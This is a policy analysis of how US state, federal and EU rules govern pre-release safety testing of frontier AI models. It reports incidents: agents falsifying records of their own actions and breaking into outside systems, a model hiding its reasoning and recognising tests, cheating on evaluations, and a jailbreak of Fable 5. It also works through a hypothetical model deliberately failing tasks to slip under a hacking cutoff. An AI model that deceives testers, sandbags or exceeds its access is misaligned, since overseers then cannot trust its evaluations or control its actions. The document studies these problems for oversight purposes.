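Antitrust officials under both recent administrations have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect big companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers with concrete concerns to discuss them.

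In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so their answers may not represent the profession, but they largely match what the officials had said. The Justice Department and the FTC were already updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

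The two agencies set a possible precedent in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, where they told companies that they could generally share technical details of threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The statement does not cover agreements about output or release dates. By that reasoning, two developers could probably tell each other about a newly discovered way that models cheat on safety tests. They would take a much greater risk by agreeing not to release any model until it had spent four weeks in testing.

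Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when the benefits are clear. That fear is a weaker excuse now that senior officials have said such work is lawful. OpenAI has since promised to develop voluntary safety standards with other developers, with or without government support.

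An agreement among American companies would still leave out Chinese ones. Axios reported that American developers and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. In the race model, this view counts as high enmity, which makes every team less careful. But he and Mowshowitz both believe that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

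Domestic law could solve part of the problem. If a statute required every developer to test for a minimum time, no company would have to trust its competitors or risk an antitrust suit by coordinating with them. A fine could serve as the penalty in the illustrative game if it exceeded what a company stood to gain by releasing early.

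## What do state and European laws require of developers?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on how developers manage the risks of their most advanced models, but none sets a minimum time for testing. The three state laws require large developers to publish and follow their own safety policies. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models, and under a voluntary code that most of them have signed, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

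California's SB 53 is titled *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, but the duties described here apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its safety section.

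| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must test | Catastrophic risks, by methods they choose | Same | Same | Systemic risks; the Code describes the methods |
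| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
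| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the Code calls for outside evaluation of models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

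The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside all three state laws, however capable it is. The California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The European AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers some models that the state laws do not.

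The next table compares how the laws treat testing and release.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any test required before release? | No named test; the developer must follow its own framework | Same | Same, from 2028 | Yes |
| Is there a minimum length? | No | No | No | No; the Code gives 20 business days as an example |
| Does an outsider check the result? | Only if the developer arranges it | Same | From 2028, an auditor checks compliance, not the model | Usually, under the Code |
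| Can an authority stop a release? | No | Not because of test results | Same as New York | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Does it mention deception or loss of control? | Both | Both | Both | Both, in the Code |
| Does it reach internal deployment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Code does; the Act's reach is disputed |

### Promises that a state can enforce

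The state laws require a developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Developers choose their own approach to each topic. For example, they must explain how they use outside testers, but they can decide how many to invite and for how long.

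A large developer releasing a model must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this summary, so companies that already publish one have little extra to write.

The laws make the framework binding once a company has published it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the company can change the framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. These laws allow changes like Anthropic's withdrawal in February 2026 of its promise to pause, described above.

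MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a 2025 version of New York's bill that would have banned developers from releasing any model that they themselves determined posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law.

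From January 2027, New York and Illinois will bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the running costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its test results. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

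Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write themselves. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, and any other materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material failures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted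 copy of the report.

The audit could catch a developer that claimed to have run tests it had skipped. But the law does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the developer's chosen tests were good enough, so a developer that promised only weak tests and ran them could pass.

### Deception and internal use

All three state laws require developers to report some deception by a model as a "critical safety incident". Deception counts only if the model misled its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

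The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 is hard to classify under this definition. The other kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any from the intrusion. Some of OpenAI's agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. If the models were large enough for California's law to cover them, OpenAI might have had to report this. But it could have argued that small falsifications meant to fool an automated scorer did not increase the risk of a catastrophe.

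The laws address internal deployment more directly by requiring the framework to explain how the company handles the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

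### What signing the European Code commits a company to

The Code is voluntary, and a developer may show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* notes that most of the relevant developers have signed it. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission's August 2025 list also named Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

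A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to run lighter tests throughout a model's development and a full risk assessment before release. The assessment must cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The company must set measurable risk levels in advance, leave a safety margin, and develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The company must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, though a substantially more capable model would rarely qualify. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

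By the day of release, the company gives the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access that outside evaluators had. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the company promptly provides an interim version. The AI Office might therefore not learn how little time outside evaluators had until the public is already using the model.

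After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it applies only to research done after a model's release.

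### The 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 of the Code says that evaluation teams should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 also requires adequate time for outside evaluators.

The figure is an example, not a binding minimum, and the word "most" leaves room for shorter evaluations. Even so, a company that allowed much less time would need a good explanation, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

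One explanation could be that the tester had prepared in advance. The 20 days include designing and analysing a test, so an organisation with a finished test might need the model for only part of that time. Most published testing windows are shorter than 20 business days, but they are hard to judge against the Code because they usually show how long a tester had access to the model rather than how long it worked on the evaluation.

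The Code's standards for test quality may be harder to meet. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and underperforming, and signatories must use advanced methods to reduce the risk of this. They must also ensure that test results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Apollo could not establish this for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the Commission has enforced

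Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with informal discussions about compliance.

The European Commission's AI Office first used its formal powers in August, when it sent developers requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to August 24, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to August 29. Some of the questions concerned security, monitoring and independent outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

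The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. These include the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

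In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not fined either company or restricted their models over the incidents.

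A case against the developers may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model during testing. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

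The exemption may protect OpenAI less than it appears to, because some of the agents in the intrusion used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public and would be hard to describe as unreleased research. The Commission could also argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, that the incidents show that OpenAI failed to assess risk during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument.

The main delays in the EU's amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, apply to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these rules were postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. According to Lawfare's *How Much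 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until it can do that routinely, it will depend heavily on what developers send it.

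### A release after three days of outside testing

Suppose a developer covered by all four laws promises outside testing in its safety framework but does not say how long the testing will last. It gives outside testers three days with a new model, publishes a system card that says so, and releases the model. The developer has met its other obligations. The UK AI Security Institute also had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, although other organisations tested that model too.

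The developer has not broken any rule in California. SB 53 required it to disclose the extent of outsiders' involvement, and it did. It would have broken the law if its framework had promised two weeks, or if the card had misleadingly described the three days as a thorough independent evaluation.

The result would be the same in New York from January 2027. In Illinois, an auditor could later confirm that the developer had kept its promise of outside testing, but would not have to say whether three days was enough.

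The EU's AI Act sets no minimum time for outside evaluation, but developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to give outside evaluators adequate time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example. A signatory that allowed only three could defend itself by showing that the testers had prepared beforehand, that their methods were quick, or that the model was no riskier than an earlier one. If it could not, it would probably have broken its commitment under the Code. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act itself before it could impose a fine.

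A fine would also have to be large enough to change the developer's decision. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, so a state penalty of that size for a first violation would hardly affect its choice. The maximum European fine of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue. Waiting another 17 business days would delay the release by about 23 calendar days, during which the company could keep selling its older models. If the maximum fine were certain, releasing early would be profitable only if the new model raised revenue by nearly half during those days. This calculation ignores any lasting loss of customers to rivals, and the maximum fine is far from certain.

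### The case for relying on disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws can point out that AI tests go out of date quickly. If a law had required a particular hacking test in 2024, every leading model might now pass it. Under the state laws, a developer can replace a test as soon as it stops being useful, and outsiders can read what the developer has promised in its published framework.

California adopted SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter and broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The new bill drew on their report, and a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom saw the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

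Disclosure can also change behaviour without a fine. Customers, journalists and investors can compare companies, so a developer may test for longer rather than admit that outsiders had three days to test its model. The New York legislature found that developers' voluntary disclosures were too inconsistent to protect the public, which is a good reason to make them compulsory. But none of the three laws requires a developer to say how many days outsiders had, so the imaginary developer could probably have left the number out.

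Critics can reply that these laws leave the most important decisions to the company that wants to release the model, and give it a reason to promise less. The company can be penalized for giving outsiders 15 days of access if its framework guarantees 20, but a guarantee of "appropriate" access is much harder to break.

New York may be able to narrow this gap without a new law. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could ask every large developer to publish how long outside testing lasted and what kind of access the testers had, which would at least allow comparison between companies. It probably could not set a minimum length, because the law mentions extra disclosure but not extra testing.

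## What does the US federal government check before release?

No federal law requires developers to test an AI model or show it to the government before releasing it. But federal agencies became much more involved in releases during 2026. They mainly test for abilities that matter to national security, especially hacking, and they rely on developers agreeing to take part. In June, the government forced one model off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another, although it had no settled procedure for either.

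### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, does not say how many of the 40-plus evaluations took place before release. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. That could let the government use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that private testers lack.

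NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no power to delay a release. It presents the work as a way to encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed about what AI can do.

### The June order

Anthropic's Mythos models made hacking the government's main concern. R&D World (2026) reported that about 50 organisations with early access to Mythos had used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Criminals or a hostile government could use the same ability to attack computer systems.

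President Trump called off the May 21 signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead in the field, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on June 2.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early.

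The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, and the public release may come later. That is about 21 business days, roughly the period the European Code gives as an example for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It also says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

R&D World reported that the review period had come down from 90 days. It also cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would last almost twice as long as the 2026 gap, while a 30-day review takes up about 60% of it. Developers can still train their next model during a review.

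### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, while officials were still designing the review. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers and that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

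According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Ten days earlier, Trump's order had stated that it did not create a mandatory permit for AI releases. The directive did not contradict the order because it relied on a different power, but its effect was much like withdrawing a permit.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

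Anthropic objected that this jailbreak was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argued that no developer can block every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to require a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

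Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that three less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop anyone from exploiting those flaws. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. Officials may also have worried that similar methods would unlock more of the model's abilities, but outsiders cannot tell because the officials' letter gave no technical reasons.

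More testing before release might not have prevented the dispute. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together already spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. But there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

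The law firm Steptoe reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security flaws in its models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. These terms reportedly appear in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic therefore accepted conditions on its future releases through negotiation rather than under a published rule.

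### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released the models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described about 20 government-approved partners. The Center for AI Safety reported that officials were again concerned about hacking.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the strongest of the models, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company concluded that Sol had not reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It agreed to the limited launch as a short-term step towards a wider release, but did not want such restrictions to become the default because they kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber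 defenders.

This was a request, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. But Fable 5 was still offline because of a government order, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate. By the end of June, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a legally defined review process instead of case-by-case decisions, according to The Decoder.

### The unpublished framework

Officials presented their review framework to the leading AI companies at the White House on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on sources and other news reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies will run the reviews.

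Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing this late reduces the risk of evaluating a checkpoint that differs from the released model, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem. It also does little about dangers that arise during training, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

The framework may do more to address internal deployment. The government would hold a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit company employees' access to it. This could make an internal accident less likely during the review, although staff may already have used the model for weeks.

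Models with downloadable weights appear to be exempt. Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones, so the exemption covers some of the models that most worry the federal government. Smaller American developers of downloadable models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only companies can read it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on September 9 to publish the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private.

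### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

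1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

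The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method or auditor. One company's auditor could spend months examining its records while another's spent a week, and both companies would have kept their promise. The auditor also checks only whether the controls work as intended, so weak controls could pass. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what the auditor found.

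Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law later might make sense.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to punish a company for breaking its promise, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the commission has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could argue that this was deceptive.

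The argument is weaker for a vague promise, such as the accord's commitment to "robust" controls. The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It would usually act after a release, and it could not punish a company for skipping a test the company never claimed to run.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, following a series of break-ins by AI agents. A new White House task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Neither step adds a test before release, but a company that expects to be held liable for an accident has more reason to test carefully.

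### Does the government test for deception?

There is no public evidence that any federal body routinely tests whether a model lies, hides its abilities or sabotages work. The table lists what each arrangement is known to cover, with UK AISI included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Does it cover the model's own conduct? | Can the government insist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Abilities and risks that affect national security | Not as far as is known | No |
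| June order and August framework | Hacking ability | Not as far as is known | No |
| Fable 5 directive | A way for users to get around safeguards | No | Yes, it did |
| GPT-5.6 request | Reportedly hacking | Not as far as is known | It only made a request |
| White House accord | Companies' own controls | Yes, but the company and its auditor do the checking | No |
| UK AISI's agreements | Hacking, safeguards and behaviour such as sabotage | Yes | No |

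CAISI's classified work might include tests of deception, but outsiders cannot know. A hacking test can also expose bad conduct by accident, as UK AISI's did when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a review focused on hacking could miss. METR caught the model cheating, as described above. OpenAI also tested whether the model could control its chain of thought when told to, a rough sign of whether it could hide its reasoning. It succeeded only 1.3% of the time, but that was about three times the rate for GPT-5.5. These findings came from a nonprofit and the developer, and although officials may have seen them too, the reported reason for limiting the launch was hacking.

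Deception could also undermine the hacking review. Suppose the NSA's cutoff were 70% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that could solve 80% but deliberately failed a quarter of those would score 60%, and might avoid being designated as a covered model. The real cutoff is classified, and the NSA's director can consider other evidence. Keeping the tasks secret helps, because developers cannot train a model on them, but the model might still recognise that it was being tested.

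UK AISI does much more public work on this problem, including published tests for sabotage of safety research. But like CAISI, it depends on developers' agreement, so its access varies. It helped test Fable 5 in June but had no early access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

American security rules can also hinder British testing. The June directive, which was meant to prevent misuse, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That would have included the British staff of the institute, which has done more public work on deception than any other government tester.

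### The case for a voluntary system

Trump mainly argues that burdensome rules could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says that he withdrew the earlier version of the June order over concerns about American competitiveness. After the September meeting, he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He and the FTC's chairman have promised to enforce existing laws strictly.

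Voluntary arrangements are easier to change than statutes. NIST says it wrote CAISI's agreements to allow a rapid response to advances in AI.

A Semafor column defended some of the secrecy, arguing that the government had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. According to the column, the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker one for hiding which models the review covers or how long it lasts.

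Developers have cooperated so far. Five signed agreements with CAISI, and after the Fable 5 dispute Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major models, as well as staff and computing power for government testers. But Anthropic made those promises while trying to get its model back on the market, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if it expected no penalty for refusing.

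### Congress and the states

The administration has also tried to stop states from making their own rules. A bill would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. An attempt to put it into a defence bill also failed. Trump then issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them (Moriarty, 2026). In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty found that the FTC's statement, published in July 2026, made no meaningful argument for overriding state laws.

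The most detailed federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, released on June 4. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and, before each release, the risks they had assessed and what they found. Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether developers were following their frameworks. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

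The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, much more than a first violation can cost under the state laws. The draft also includes safety-testing requirements, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

In exchange, the draft would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. The ban would probably block much of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Both the ban and the new audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's support, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

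A separate Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would override state laws only where they conflict with it. By August, Trahan was also co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian body in charge of overseeing advanced AI. She argued that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in early January will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (December 1, 2026) that AI had been an important issue for many voters but that it was still unclear what Congress would do about it. They expected that states might move faster, because Democrats had also taken full control of six more state governments.

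## Which proposed changes would close which gaps?

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei published an outline for American AI legislation whose five principles cover most of the changes now under discussion. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on the conservative blog Hot Air, gives the details. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the model. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company. Developers could not use a significantly better model to help build its successors for perhaps its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities.

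Several of these changes would give testers more time or staff, which helps little if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

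Extra test runs can compensate for a model that recognises a random half of its tests, by the arithmetic given earlier, but not for one that recognises every version of the most revealing scenarios. In the second case, testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model's training rewarded.

### A waiting period before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes that staff use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so an auditor can check which version the developer tested without keeping a copy of the model.

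Lawmakers would set the wait at 10 calendar days and might later raise it to 90. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

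The auditor could let the developer respond to a specific emergency by using one named checkpoint early, such as a patched model that could counter a harmful one. The standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission. Developers could keep training a checkpoint while it waits. Wang decided against blocking this because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, and because improved training methods would build up during the wait and could then cause a sudden jump in ability.

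If a developer files a hash on March 1 and the wait is 10 days, staff can start using the model on March 11. If the developer then finds a fault and finishes retraining the model on March 8, the new version needs a new hash, and staff must wait until March 18. This rule would prevent a company from testing one version and using another. It would also delay repairs, since a developer that fixed a fault on the last day of a 90-day wait would have to wait another 90 days. Wang mentions counting the wait from a sufficiently similar checkpoint, which would reduce the delay but bring back some doubt about which version the results describe.

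Ten calendar days contain only about seven business days, compared with the 20 in the European Code. miclchen found the same figure in AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that says substantially novel systems often need at least 20 business days. Wang's wait would have to last about 28 calendar days to match.

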